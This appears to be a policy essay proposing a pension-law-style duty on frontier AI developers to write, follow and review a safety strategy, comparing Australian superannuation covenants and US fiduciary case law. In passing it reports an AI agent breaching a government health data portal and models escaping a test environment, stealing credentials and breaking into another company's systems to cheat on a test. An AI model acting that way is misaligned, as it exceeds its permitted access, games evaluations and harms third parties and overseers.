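# Fiduciary and trustee duties as a way to govern frontier AI developers

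## The proposed duty and the problem it answers

A trustee-style duty for artificial intelligence would legally require each company that builds the most powerful AI models to write a strategy for keeping its models safe, follow it, and review it regularly. A company that failed to do any of these would pay a penalty to the state. The duty is based on pension law, which requires pension fund trustees to do something similar with their members' savings. No country appears to impose the duty on AI companies in this form, although several have laws or plans that contain parts of it.

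### What developers know and regulators do not

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, explain chemistry and operate a web browser, so nobody can work out its dangers from a list of intended uses. The Australian Government describes frontier models as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", as quoted in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Under that description, an unchanged model can drop out of the category when a better one arrives.

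A developer knows things about its model that outsiders cannot find out by using it. It chose the training data and ran the tests, including any it did not publish. Lange (2026) notes in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that users of an AI assistant have no access to the training data, the evaluation procedures, the monitoring systems or the process by which the developer revises the product. A regulator with no legal power to demand access is not much better off. Even with access, a regulator would need people who can interpret the material, and many of them work for the developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should implement its frontier AI law, accepts that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise.

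Developers also have commercial reasons to keep what they know to themselves. According to a summary by the asset manager Amundi, the International AI Safety Report 2026 makes this point and also finds that tests before release do not reliably predict how risky a model will be in the world, and that the internal workings of models remain poorly understood. So even though the developer knows more than the regulator, any safety plan it writes is partly a guess that it will have to correct.

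Lawmakers therefore face what Singer and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench policies that do not work, and if they wait, they leave the public exposed. Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, argues that a government has no defined test to replicate or verify unless developers make claims about their models. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that wants strict liability for AI harms, says that victims cannot prove negligence in court when the design, training and safety choices are hidden inside a few laboratories.

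In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The federal government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, described the direct implications as minor. A strict deadline for reporting incidents might have prevented the delay, so the case is better evidence for incident reporting than for a safety strategy. It still shows that a government can go months without knowing what a developer's model has done to the government's own systems.

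The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that lawmakers should draw on AI developers' expertise, but that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. It also alleges that all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety promises in the past two years or found ways around them. This is an advocacy group's interpretation of the record, but the conflict of interest would exist even if every developer had so far kept its promises.

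### Fiduciaries and trustees

Long before AI existed, the law had to deal with the same problem, in which one person has the knowledge and the power, could profit from misusing them, and answers to somebody who cannot check how they are used.

Suppose a grandmother leaves $200,000 to an eight-year-old girl and appoints the girl's uncle to look after the money until she turns eighteen. The uncle is a trustee, because he holds and manages property for someone else. He must act for the benefit of the girl, who is called the beneficiary. A trustee is one kind of fiduciary, a person or body legally required to act for another's benefit in matters entrusted to them. Company directors and professional advisers can also be fiduciaries.

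The uncle owes his niece a duty of loyalty. He must put her interests before his own and avoid conflicts between the two. Unless the will allows it, he may not lend the money to his own restaurant, even at a fair rate of interest, because he would be acting for both the lender and the borrower. He also owes her a duty of prudence, which means acting with the care, skill and diligence of a competent person in the same role. He would probably breach this duty by leaving the whole sum in a current account for ten years or by putting it all into one mining company.

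An uncle can keep one duty and break the other. He fails in prudence if he is honest but never looks at the account, and he fails in loyalty if he invests well but takes a secret commission, even though the girl ends up richer. If he chooses a sensible portfolio and it falls with the market, he has done nothing wrong, because the law judges his conduct and not the result. Lange similarly argues that AI companies can breach obligations to their users even when no user is harmed. This matters for frontier AI because a regulator would much rather act on carelessness than wait for its consequences.

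Pension trustees are in the same position as the uncle, but with thousands of beneficiaries. According to Pension Policy International's *How fiduciary duty is shaping pension fund attitudes towards climate risk*, most Western legal systems require them to act in good faith in the best interests of the beneficiaries and never to use the power to invest for their own ends. Donald (2025), in *Super Fund Trusteeship and AI*, adds that a trustee must give "real and genuine consideration" to every exercise of power, and must exercise discretion personally unless authorised to delegate. A trustee who signs whatever a consultant recommends has not met this standard, even if the advice is good.

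Boine (2023), in *Fiduciary Principles in AI*, uses four marks of a fiduciary relationship from the legal scholar Tamar Frankel: one side offers expertise, the other entrusts it with power, doing so creates a risk, and monitoring would be too expensive for the weaker side. Frontier developers plainly have the expertise, and the risk and the expense of monitoring are also present. The entrustment is harder to find, since the public never gave OpenAI or Google anything to look after. Lange argues that a developer has in effect undertaken to act in a user's interest if it designs an assistant to present itself as acting for that user, and so invites the user's reliance. This argument does not obviously cover a hospital patient who has never used the product but whose records disappear in an attack carried out with its help.

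For that reason, the trustee-style duty draws more on the duty of prudence than on the duty of loyalty. A statute would create it, so no court would need to find that developers are already fiduciaries.

The word "trustee" also describes the people who run Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a gradually increasing number of the company's directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The trustee-style duty would instead fall on the company itself, whoever ran it.

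### The duty in one sentence

A statute could state the core of the duty like this:

> A frontier developer must write a safety strategy fitted to its own models and operations, follow it, and review it regularly. A developer that fails to do any of these is liable to a civil penalty.

*Writing the strategy.* The strategy must be fitted to the particular developer. A company that lets anyone download its models has different problems from one that keeps them on its own servers, because it cannot take back downloaded copies. A company whose agents act on outside websites has problems that a plain chatbot does not raise. A developer that copied a competitor's document and changed only the name would not meet this part of the duty.

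The safety strategy is a separate document from developers' existing safety frameworks, which describe how they handle severe risks. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve that had done so. California and New York have since passed laws requiring developers to write and follow such protocols, although, according to *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, the companies still write their own protocols and conduct their own evaluations. A developer could reasonably start from its existing framework when writing its strategy.

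Once the strategy is in force, the developer must follow it. If the developer has committed in the strategy to test every new model before release for the ability to assist a cyberattack, releasing an untested model is a breach, and the regulator does not have to prove that the model was dangerous. However, holding developers to their promises gives them a reason to promise little. One of the main choices in designing the duty is therefore whether the law should also contain an adequacy standard, meaning a legal test of whether the strategy is good enough for the risk. ARI claims that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate in this sense.

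The proposed duty includes reviewing the strategy. The uncle's plan for a girl of eight would be wrong for a girl of seventeen who needs the money next year. Models change much faster than children do, and the developer keeps learning about them from both tests and incidents. A strategy that made sense when the company adopted it can become useless even if everyone follows it exactly.

A civil penalty is a sum that a court or regulator orders a wrongdoer to pay to the state without a criminal conviction. Unlike damages, which are paid to a victim, it doesn't require that anyone was harmed. Under the trustee-style duty, a developer could owe a penalty for failing to carry out a review, even in a year when nothing went wrong.

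### Between broad principles and detailed rules

Principles-based regulation sets broad aims and lets the company decide how to meet them, while prescriptive regulation specifies the steps the company must take. *From Principles to Rules*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of a principle that AI systems should be safe and secure, and of a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. The paper argues that rules give more certainty and are easier to enforce, but that they go out of date quickly and encourage companies to produce the required documents and procedures without reducing the underlying risk. Principles adapt better but are harder to enforce, because the parties must first argue over what the principle requires in each case.

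The trustee-style duty is meant as a middle way between the two. The state would require the developer to write a strategy, follow it and review it, but the developer would decide the content because it is better able to do so. The regulator could then hold the company to the written strategy without having to guess in advance what the next generation of models will need. Scholars call this general approach management-based regulation, in which the law requires a company to analyse its own risks, plan for them and act on them.

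Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, made much the same case in Sydney on 8 October 2026. According to iXBT's *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language news report, he said that voluntary codes are often too weak when companies face competitive pressure, and that detailed rules become outdated with each new generation of models. He proposed that the state set a standard for the company's safety process and leave the company responsible for finding, testing and managing the risks. The comparisons listed in the report were workplace safety, critical infrastructure, banking supervision and parts of aviation safety, but not pensions.

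The middle course uses the developer's knowledge by letting the developer draft part of its own obligations, which is close to what ARI objects to. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how hard the regulator can push back on a thin strategy, and a regulator that knows less than the company starts at a disadvantage.

### Where the proposal comes from

No published text appears to set out this duty for AI as a whole. The design combines existing law, mainly Australian and UK pension law, with proposals that each contain part of it.

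Lange's argument is the closest on the fiduciary side. It derives duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour that developers of AI assistants owe to individual users, and it concerns matters such as emotional reliance and products designed to hold attention. It builds on an older suggestion that online services should count as "information fiduciaries" for the people whose data they hold, which other legal scholars have persistently criticised. Neither addresses the risk that a model poses to people who do not use it.

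Other proposals come closer on that risk but don't use fiduciary language. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that frontier developers should have expanded duties of care and should comprehensively document their safety practices. US senators were discussing a duty of care in September 2026. Under the version described in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send in government auditors. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and a written strategy is one way to make the term more specific. ARI (2026) wants the federal government to hold every covered developer's published safety framework to minimum standards. Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would require published safety plans and regular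 reviews by outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Australia has gone furthest towards combining these elements. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate to require frontier AI companies to maintain and publish safety frameworks, manage serious risks and allow independent evaluation. A new regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties". Piper Alderman notes that there is no draft legislation yet and no threshold for which companies it would cover.

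A separate Australian bill, still an exposure draft, already contains many of the mechanisms such a duty would need. It would place a "digital duty of care" on online services, including some that use AI. According to Mondaq's *Digital Duty Of Care* (2026), providers would have to assess foreseeable risks, adopt safeguards and regularly review how well they work, and companies could face civil penalties of up to $109.2 million. However, the bill covers people's safety online, not the hazards of training and releasing a frontier model.

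Pension law offers a working example, which these proposals lack, of a regulator taking fiduciaries to court over how they planned and monitored. Australia's corporate regulator began civil proceedings against two pension trustees, Equity Trustees and Diversa, after the collapse of two Australian investment funds, Shield and First Guardian, in which nearly 12,000 people had put about $1.1 billion. Allens' *Enforcement action against the superannuation sector peaks in 2025* reports that the regulator alleges failures of due diligence, monitoring and investment governance, and relies on statutory duties that include care, skill and diligence.

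## How pension law makes trustees write, follow and review a strategy

Australians save for retirement through superannuation funds. Employers pay into a fund for each worker, and a trustee, often a company, invests the money. Section 52 of the *Superannuation Industry (Supervision) Act 1993* sets out what the trustee must do for the fund's members.

Under the section, the law treats every fund's governing rules as containing certain promises by the trustee, called "covenants", even if the rules leave them out. Some covenants cover the trustee's general conduct, while others require it to have strategies for investment, risk and other matters. The trustee-style duty for AI takes its three steps from the strategy covenants, which would be much weaker without the general ones.

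### The general duties

A trustee must act honestly and use "the same degree of care, skill and diligence as a prudent superannuation trustee". This is a professional standard because the Act defines a superannuation trustee as someone whose business includes acting as a trustee and investing money for beneficiaries. People who run a small fund for themselves only have to match an ordinary prudent person looking after the property of someone they feel morally bound to provide for. The trustee of a large fund therefore can't excuse a bad decision on the grounds that a sensible amateur would have made it too.

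The trustee must also act in the "best financial interests" of the beneficiaries. Donald (2022) traces this duty to a British pensions case, *Cowan v Scargill*, and says it entered the Act through a 1992 law reform report. The word "financial" was added later, but lawyers already understood the duty narrowly. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills explains in *The purpose of super, community expectations and the interests of members* that the trustee promises to carry out the trust on its terms, which for a superannuation fund means providing retirement benefits rather than looking after members' general welfare.

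When a trustee's interests conflict with its members', it must put the members' interests first. Suppose a bank owns the trustee and wants it to invest members' money in the bank's own expensive products. The trustee must ensure that the conflict does not harm the members, and under section 52 this obligation overrides conflicting duties its executives and employees have under company law.

The proposed AI duty gives a company a reason to promise little. A pension trustee has much less reason to do so, because its general duties require professional care in everything that affects the fund, including drafting its strategies. The covenants are also cumulative, so keeping one does not excuse breaking another. A trustee that adopted a two-line investment strategy and followed it could still lose in court, because a prudent trustee would have written a better one.

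An AI statute that copied only the duty to write, follow and review a strategy would leave out this protection. To include it, the statute would need either a general duty of care or a standard for judging whether the strategy is adequate. A duty of care would be harder to apply to AI developers than to pension trustees. A court can learn what a prudent trustee does by looking at other trustees, but only a few companies train frontier models. If they all neglected the same precaution, comparing them would not reveal it.

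### One formula for five strategies

Section 52 requires the trustee of a large fund to "formulate, review regularly and give effect to" strategies for investments, insurance, risk management and retirement income, and for reserves if the fund has any. Giving effect to a strategy means following it, so the phrase contains all three steps of the trustee-style duty.

The investment strategy has the most detailed list of things to consider. Under section 52(6), the trustee must have regard to:

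- the risk and likely return of the investments, given the trustee's objectives and the fund's expected cash needs
- the mix of investments, including the danger of too little diversification
- how easily the fund can turn its investments into cash when it needs to
- whether reliable information about the investments' value is available
- the fund's ability to pay what it owes now and later
- the expected tax consequences
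- the costs the fund might incur
- any other relevant matters.

A trustee must weigh all of these, but the list does not determine the result. It sets no maximum share for property or minimum for cash. A fund with mostly young members might reasonably hold a toll road that would take a year to sell, while a fund about to pay out many pensions might not. Both trustees would have to consider liquidity and be able to defend their decisions.

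The list could be adapted for AI fairly easily. The item about reliable valuations is especially useful, because the trustee must consider how good its information is as well as what it shows. A developer could similarly be required to consider whether its safety tests are reliable before using their results. The equivalent of liquidity might be how quickly the developer can withdraw a model, which would be a strong reason not to release one for anyone to download.

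The rules for insurance are slightly different, because the trustee's strategy must contain provisions on the kinds and levels of cover, the reasons for offering them given the makeup of the membership, and the method of choosing an insurer. The trustee may also only offer cover whose cost "does not inappropriately erode" members' retirement income. This is a limited adequacy standard, since a trustee could follow its insurance strategy and still break the law by charging a 22-year-old too much for cover.

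The risk management strategy is closest in subject to an AI safety strategy, but section 52 gives the least detail on its contents. The strategy must relate to the trustee's activities, including proposed ones, and to the risks of operating the fund, with no list of factors to consider. The trustee must also maintain financial resources to cover operational risk, meaning the risk that something goes wrong in running the fund, such as a failed computer system. An AI law could similarly require a developer to set money aside for accidents, although nobody has a good way to work out how much.

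The Act also sets some rules that a trustee's strategy cannot override. It prohibits funds from lending to their members, restricts borrowing, and limits how much a fund can invest in businesses connected with the employer. Lawmakers left most matters to trustees' discretion but did not want to rely on their judgment in these few. An AI law could also include firm rules, for example by banning the release of a model that had failed a specified test, whatever the developer's strategy allowed.

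### The retirement income covenant

The closest model for the AI duty is the retirement income covenant, which took effect on 1 July 2022. It addresses the problem of retirees living on less than they could afford. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the funds, notes in an information paper that many people die with most of the wealth they had at retirement.

Suppose a nurse retires at 67 with $400,000. She could spend all of it on a lifetime annuity, which pays an income until she dies, but then she might be unable to get at $30,000 when the roof needs replacing. If she keeps the money in an ordinary account, she can pay for the roof, but she might run out of money at 88, or worry about this so much that she hardly spends anything.

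Under section 52AA, the trustee is to help its members achieve and balance three objectives: maximising expected income over retirement, managing the risks to that income, and keeping flexible access to savings. The risks include living longer than expected, poor investment returns and inflation. Nobody can fully achieve all three at once, and the Act contains no formula for trading one off against another.

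The government does not prescribe a product either. APRA describes the covenant as principles-based and notes that a trustee may help members use products outside its own fund. According to Investment Magazine's *Reimagining fund governance in a post covenant world* (2025), each trustee devises its own strategy within broad parameters. The government also wanted to preserve choice and competition (Goh, *Retirement income covenant position paper released*, 2021), and a compulsory annuity would have worked against both.

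The strategy has to suit the fund's members. The trustee decides which members count as retired or approaching retirement, and it can divide them into groups that it treats differently. A 2021 draft explanation of the law, the Australian Treasury's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Measures for a Later Sitting) Bill*, suggests that trustees might consider age, gender and employment status. Construction workers often stop work early because of injuries, so the trustee of their fund would probably count members as approaching retirement at a different age than the trustee of a fund for university staff would.

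Trustees also decide what "period of retirement" means for the strategy and, within limits, what "retirement income" means. This is a lot of freedom, because someone who defines the terms of a test can make it much easier to pass. The Act partly makes up for it by requiring a record. Under section 52(8A), the trustee must:

- take reasonable steps to gather the information it needs
- put the strategy in writing
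- record each of these determinations and every other decision it considers significant, with reasons
- record what it did to gather the information, and why
- publish a summary on the fund's website.

This is the only one of the five strategies for which section 52 itself requires a written record and a public summary. The record of reasons is probably the most valuable part for AI. A developer also has to define terms such as "dangerous capability" and "new model". If it decided that an updated model was not "new" and so needed no fresh tests, the regulator could ask for the reasons the developer wrote down at the time. That would make it harder for the company to invent a better explanation after an accident.

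Publishing only a summary also makes sense for a safety strategy, since the full document might help someone attack the company's systems. But the company chooses what to leave out, so someone outside it would still have to read the whole strategy.

The three retirement objectives all serve the same person. The nurse benefits from both a higher income and being able to pay for her roof, so the trustee is balancing one of her interests against another. A frontier developer would often be balancing the public's safety against its own revenue, and asking it to "achieve and balance" those two objectives would let it sacrifice other people's safety. An AI version would need objectives that all serve the public, such as preventing severe harm, detecting it early and limiting it when prevention fails.

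### Standards and review dates

The Act leaves much of the detail to APRA, which can make prudential standards for trustees. SPS 530 covers investment governance, and SPS 515 covers strategic planning and outcomes for members. The covenants require trustees, for example, to comply with these standards when handling conflicts of interest and when setting aside money for operational risk. APRA can also use the standards to add matters that trustees must compare in their yearly assessments.

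This lets the regulator change the details without asking Parliament to rewrite the duty. That flexibility would be even more useful for AI, since a test of dangerous capabilities might be out of date within a year. But the regulator needs enough expertise to write good standards, and a flexible duty can gradually turn into a detailed rulebook as the standards pile up.

Section 52 requires trustees to review the five strategies "regularly" but sets no fixed interval, so the word could mean every year for one fund and something else for another. In the UK, section 35 of the Pensions Act 1995 requires trustees to keep a written statement of investment principles and review it at set intervals. The regulator can therefore easily prove a missed review by checking the dates. The UK added climate governance regulations in 2021, with fines for trustees who do not comply.

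Australia does set deadlines for some related tasks. The *Treasury Laws Amendment (Improving Accountability and Member Outcomes in Superannuation Measures)* (2019) added covenants that require trustees of most funds to decide in writing every year whether each of their main products is promoting its members' financial interests. They must compare its fees, returns and investment risk with those of competing products, consider whether the investment and insurance strategies suit the members, and publish the result within 28 days. The investment strategy for MySuper, the standard product, must include a ten-year return target and a suitable level of risk, and the trustee must update both every year.

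APRA separately assesses the performance of these standard products, and of some others, every financial year. A trustee must tell members if their product fails, and the Act provides for further consequences after two failures in a row. A trustee can therefore write a careful strategy, follow it and review it on time, and still fail APRA's test of the results. The basic trustee-style duty includes no outside test of results.

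### The duty to keep watching

In *Tibble v. Edison Int'l* (2015), a dispute over fees, the U.S. Supreme Court explained why one good decision at the start is not enough. Members of a retirement plan for employees of Edison, an energy company, sued the plan's managers in 2007. The plan offered six investment funds at retail prices, although large investors could buy practically identical versions for less. The plan had added three of the funds in 1999 and the other three in 2002.

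The members won on the 2002 funds. For the 1999 funds, the managers relied on a time limit that generally barred claims more than six years after a breach. The lower courts agreed with the managers. They counted the six years from the original selection, and held that only a significant change in circumstances could have required the managers to do a full new review.

The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. Under trust law, the duty to monitor investments and remove bad ones is separate from the duty to choose them carefully. Failing to monitor can therefore be a new breach, even if the investment was chosen years ago and nothing significant has changed since. The Court held that trust law requires a regular review whose nature and timing depend on the circumstances, but it did not decide what kind of review the managers should have carried out.

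Mann (2015) notes in *Opinion analysis* that an investment that was prudent when the trustees made it can become imprudent later. Applied to AI, this reasoning would mean that a developer still has work to do after it tests and releases a model. Even if the model's files have not changed, users might find a way around its safeguards six months later, or somebody might connect it to new tools that make it more dangerous.

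A fund manager who discovers a bad investment can usually sell it, but a duty to remove a model that has become dangerous would come too late if people had already downloaded it. The developer's duties would therefore have to apply mainly to the original decision to release the model.

### How breach came to carry civil penalties

For its first 25 years, the Act contained no civil penalty for breaking the section 52 covenants, though people who lost money could sue for compensation. The 2019 amending Act added section 54B, which makes the covenants of both trustees and their directors civil penalty provisions for breaches on or after 6 April 2019. APRA (2019), which gained the power to bring civil penalty cases, welcomed the change and noted that its new powers included some that Commissioner Kenneth Hayne had recommended.

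Until then, a careless trustee paid nothing if its carelessness caused no loss, or if the members who lost money never sued. Most members would lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. These problems would be worse with AI, because the victim of an accident might find it very hard to trace it to a particular model.

The same Act raised the maximum penalty from 2,000 to 2,400 penalty units, whose dollar value the government adjusts. SMS Magazine, a publication on small funds, put the old maximum at $420,000, which would make the new one $504,000. *Green light for changes to improve super*, an SBS news report from the time, put the maximum at $500,000 or five years in prison. An AI law with the same maximum fine would do little to deter a frontier developer. The proposed penalty under Australia's digital duty of care is $109.2 million, more than 200 times as large.

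Prison requires proof of dishonesty or intention, but a trustee can face civil consequences even for an unintentional breach, such as forgetting to review its strategy.

Two further provisions would be worth copying. The first prevents a fund's rules from letting the trustee pay a penalty out of the fund's assets, which would make the members pay for the trustee's breach of its duty to them. The second lets a trustee defend itself against a suit over an investment loss by proving that it complied with all of the relevant covenants in each act that led to the loss. This protects a trustee that took care and was unlucky, but it would not obviously protect one that followed a poor strategy, because the relevant covenants include the duty of care.

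If an AI law included a similar defence but no general duty of care, a developer could write an undemanding strategy, follow it, and use that to defend itself against claims from people its model had harmed. The defence is fair to those people only if the law also requires the strategy to be good.

### From pensions to AI

The table sets out how each part of pension law might carry over.

| Pension law | What the trustee must do | Possible duty of a frontier developer |
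|---|---|---|
| General duty of care | Act as a prudent professional trustee would | Act as a competent developer would, including when drafting the strategy |
| Best financial interests | Serve members' interest in retirement benefits | No close equivalent; the law could make public safety the purpose of the strategy |
| Investment strategy | Weigh eight listed matters | Weigh matters such as the model's abilities, the reliability of tests and how quickly the company could withdraw it |
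| Risk management strategy | Cover the trustee's activities and the risks of running the fund, and hold money against operational risk | Cover training, internal use and release, and hold money or insurance against accidents |
| Retirement income strategy | Balance set objectives for its own members, record reasons and publish a summary | Pursue set safety objectives for its own models, record reasons and publish a summary |
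| Yearly assessment | Compare each product with its competitors and publish the result | Compare each model's safety results with competitors', if common tests exist |
| Continuing duty to monitor | Keep reviewing investments already made | Keep reviewing models already released |
| Civil penalty | Pay for a breach without using members' money | Pay for failing to write, follow or review the strategy |

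The analogy is weakest where pension law depends on the trustee holding other people's property. The members' money was never the trustee's, so the law can reasonably require the trustee to put their interests first. APRA can also cancel the licence a trustee needs, or remove the trustee of a fund that is open to the public, and another trustee can then look after the savings. A frontier developer owns its models and employs the people who understand them, and a government could not easily transfer either to a replacement. An AI regulator would therefore depend far more on penalties than APRA does.

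A pension fund also has a list of its beneficiaries. The trustee knows their ages and balances and can write to them when a product fails. Beneficiaries can question the directors at an annual meeting and sue over a loss, as the Edison employees did. The people a frontier model might harm have no such meeting, and some have never heard of the company. They also disagree about what they want. One person may want a medical model released immediately, while another is more worried about its misuse. Pension trustees also have to treat different groups of members fairly, but they can compare the effects in dollars.

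Measurement is the hardest problem. Trustees can use long records of investment returns, inflation and how long people live. These records let a trustee set a ten-year target and let APRA see whether one fund is doing worse than others, even though they don't predict the future. Frontier AI has no comparable record of severe accidents, and the models change before one can build up. A developer could report that it had reduced a serious risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and a regulator might have no way to tell whether either number was right.

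Diversification does not carry over well to AI developers either. A trustee may hold a risky investment if the rest of the fund can absorb the loss, and prudent trustees often do. But a developer's safe models do not make up for one that helps someone cause a disaster, so the developer has to justify each dangerous model separately, even if its overall record is excellent.

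## Who would owe the duty, and to whom

Unlike a pension fund, a frontier developer has no register of members, so the statute's drafters would have to decide whom the duty protects. They could choose users of the developer's models, the company and its shareholders, or the public.

A duty owed only to a developer's users or shareholders would not cover everyone its models could harm. Suppose criminals use a frontier model to find a weakness in a hospital's computer system, then lock the hospital out of its records. A woman due for surgery that week has to wait two months, and her condition gets worse. She has never used the model and owns no shares in the company that trained it.

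### Users

Jack Balkin, an American law professor, proposed in 2014 that online companies should owe fiduciary duties to their users. *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (Balkin, 2015) defines an information fiduciary as someone who takes on special duties regarding the information they obtain through a relationship. Doctors and lawyers are the traditional examples. Their clients depend on their expertise, can't easily check what they do, and are expected to trust them. Balkin argues that many online services are in a similar position because they keep their operations secret while encouraging people to rely on them. He accepts that these services' duties might be narrower than a doctor's.

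Balkin's later version, *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), lists duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. These would follow the data, so a company could share it only with others who had accepted the same duties. Balkin would also protect anyone whose data a company collects in the course of its business, even if they aren't a user.

This extension is the closest the proposal comes to covering the hospital patient, but it doesn't cover her, because the hospital collected her records and the developer never had them. Even if the developer had trained its model on her old blog posts, the duty would govern only its use of the posts, not the attack.

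A duty to users could even make her position slightly worse. The users here are the criminals, and Balkin wants the government to need a warrant to get a user's data from an information fiduciary. That protection is reasonable for most people, but a developer that noticed someone probing a hospital's defences would have to work out whether it could warn anybody. The statute would therefore need an exception for serious threats to others.

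The best-known critics of the proposal are Lina Khan and David Pozen, then both at Columbia Law School. In *Symposium*, they summarise their objections, using Facebook as the main example. Facebook's directors already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders, because the company makes money by using personal data to sell advertising. They also argue that Facebook provides access to a network rather than exercising professional judgment for each customer, as a doctor does. They doubt that users have meaningfully agreed to the relationship, since surveys suggest that over two-thirds don't know the company classifies their interests and traits.

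Khan and Pozen's larger worry, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, is that the information fiduciary idea could make people complacent about the power of large platforms and lead them to give up on stronger regulation too early.

In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch replies that the supposed conflict of duties comes largely from confusion about who owes which duty. Under Balkin's proposal, the company would owe a duty to its users, while its directors would still owe theirs to shareholders. When Goldman Sachs acts as an investment adviser, for example, the firm owes fiduciary duties to its clients, and nobody thinks this puts its directors in an impossible position. Directors have to pursue profit within the law, so they can't order the company to break a legal duty even if that would be profitable. Tuch also points out that the law often imposes fiduciary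 duties because of temptations like the company's strong interest in exploiting its users.

Tuch seems to be right about the law. But he concedes that a strong version of the duty might require big changes to how these companies operate, which may be part of why legislators have not adopted it. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* notes that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under the common law, and argues that Balkin's framework is more useful as a model for legislation.

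Three works published in 2026 try to revive the idea for AI. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, thinks it failed for platforms because they have no defined purpose, users do not delegate anything meaningful to them, and users are not vulnerable through trust in the way fiduciary law requires. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, roles that meet all three conditions. A court would look at how the company marketed and designed the system, what the system told the user about itself, and how the user relied on it. A chatbot that tells a grieving man it will always look after him could create a fiduciary duty for the company that deployed it, even if the company's advertising never mentioned grief. Marks believes courts could start applying this test now, and that companies should not be able to use their terms of service to avoid the duty.

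Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, are more doubtful about the courts. They are concerned with agents that buy, book and negotiate for people. A travel agent of this kind might reserve an expensive hotel owned by the developer's business partner and never mention a cheaper one with better reviews. They want both the developer of the model and the company that offers the agent to owe the user a duty of loyalty. It would require them to:

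- disclose business relationships that could influence the agent's choices
- not steer users towards their own products in ways that materially harm the users' interests
- use data from the task only for the task, unless the user gives informed consent to something else
- get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones.

They argue that the common law probably won't impose this duty, because an agency relationship requires the person giving instructions to control the agent directly, so Congress would have to create it. Their model is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, the main US law on private pensions, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. On the conflict with shareholders, they answer that healthcare and finance companies already manage duties to patients and clients alongside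 duties to investors.

Lange sets out the fullest list of duties. The duty of loyalty forbids a developer to let its interest in keeping people engaged shape the assistant at their expense. The duty of care requires the developer to find out what it needs to know. The duty of good faith limits the purposes for which it can change a product that people depend on, and the duty of candour requires it to tell them about important changes.

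Lange argues that a developer breaches its duty of care if it could detect a pattern of harm but doesn't look for it, even if it could not have prevented the harm. Without such a rule, a developer can benefit from not running a test whose result might be embarrassing. This duty to investigate would be worth adopting even in a law that had nothing to do with users.

None of these proposals would protect the patient in the hospital attack. Marks limits the duty to what the system undertook to do for its user, Genasci Smith and colleagues limit it to the task the user delegated, and Lange takes no position on duties to society. The system might even be serving its user very well by helping with the attack.

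There may also be no user. Genasci Smith and colleagues mention that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, stolen credentials and broken into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. OpenAI was running the models itself, so a law protecting only people who delegate tasks to an agent would not have applied.

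### The company and its shareholders

Directors already have some duty to watch for disasters. The most influential rules come from Delaware, where many large American companies are registered. Its courts hold that directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. A judgment in Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* states that "stockholders' best interest must always, within legal limits, be the end". Directors can consider the interests of employees, neighbours or hospital patients, but only as a means to that end.

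Under the business judgment rule, courts will also generally not second-guess an informed decision that directors made honestly and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. The rule would usually protect a board that carefully considered a model's risks and released the model anyway.

The law treats a board that never considered the risks differently. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, a healthcare company had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. The judge approved a settlement of the shareholders' lawsuit, but explained that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches the board. He added that a claim that directors failed to do so is perhaps the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

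The Delaware Supreme Court later held that a plaintiff has to prove either that the directors completely failed to set up a system for reporting and control, or that they set one up and then consciously ignored it. In both cases the plaintiff has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Showing that they were careless or that the system worked poorly is not enough.

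These claims almost always failed for many years before *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The shareholder's complaint alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it, and no procedure requiring managers to report problems, and that warnings managers received never reached the board. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to continue because food safety was central to a company that only made ice cream, and the directors appeared to have made no effort to oversee it. The court rejected the argument that following ordinary food regulations was enough.

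A similar case followed the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAXs, which killed 346 people. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, let shareholders pursue claims that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. As in *Marchand*, the court was deciding whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a breach.

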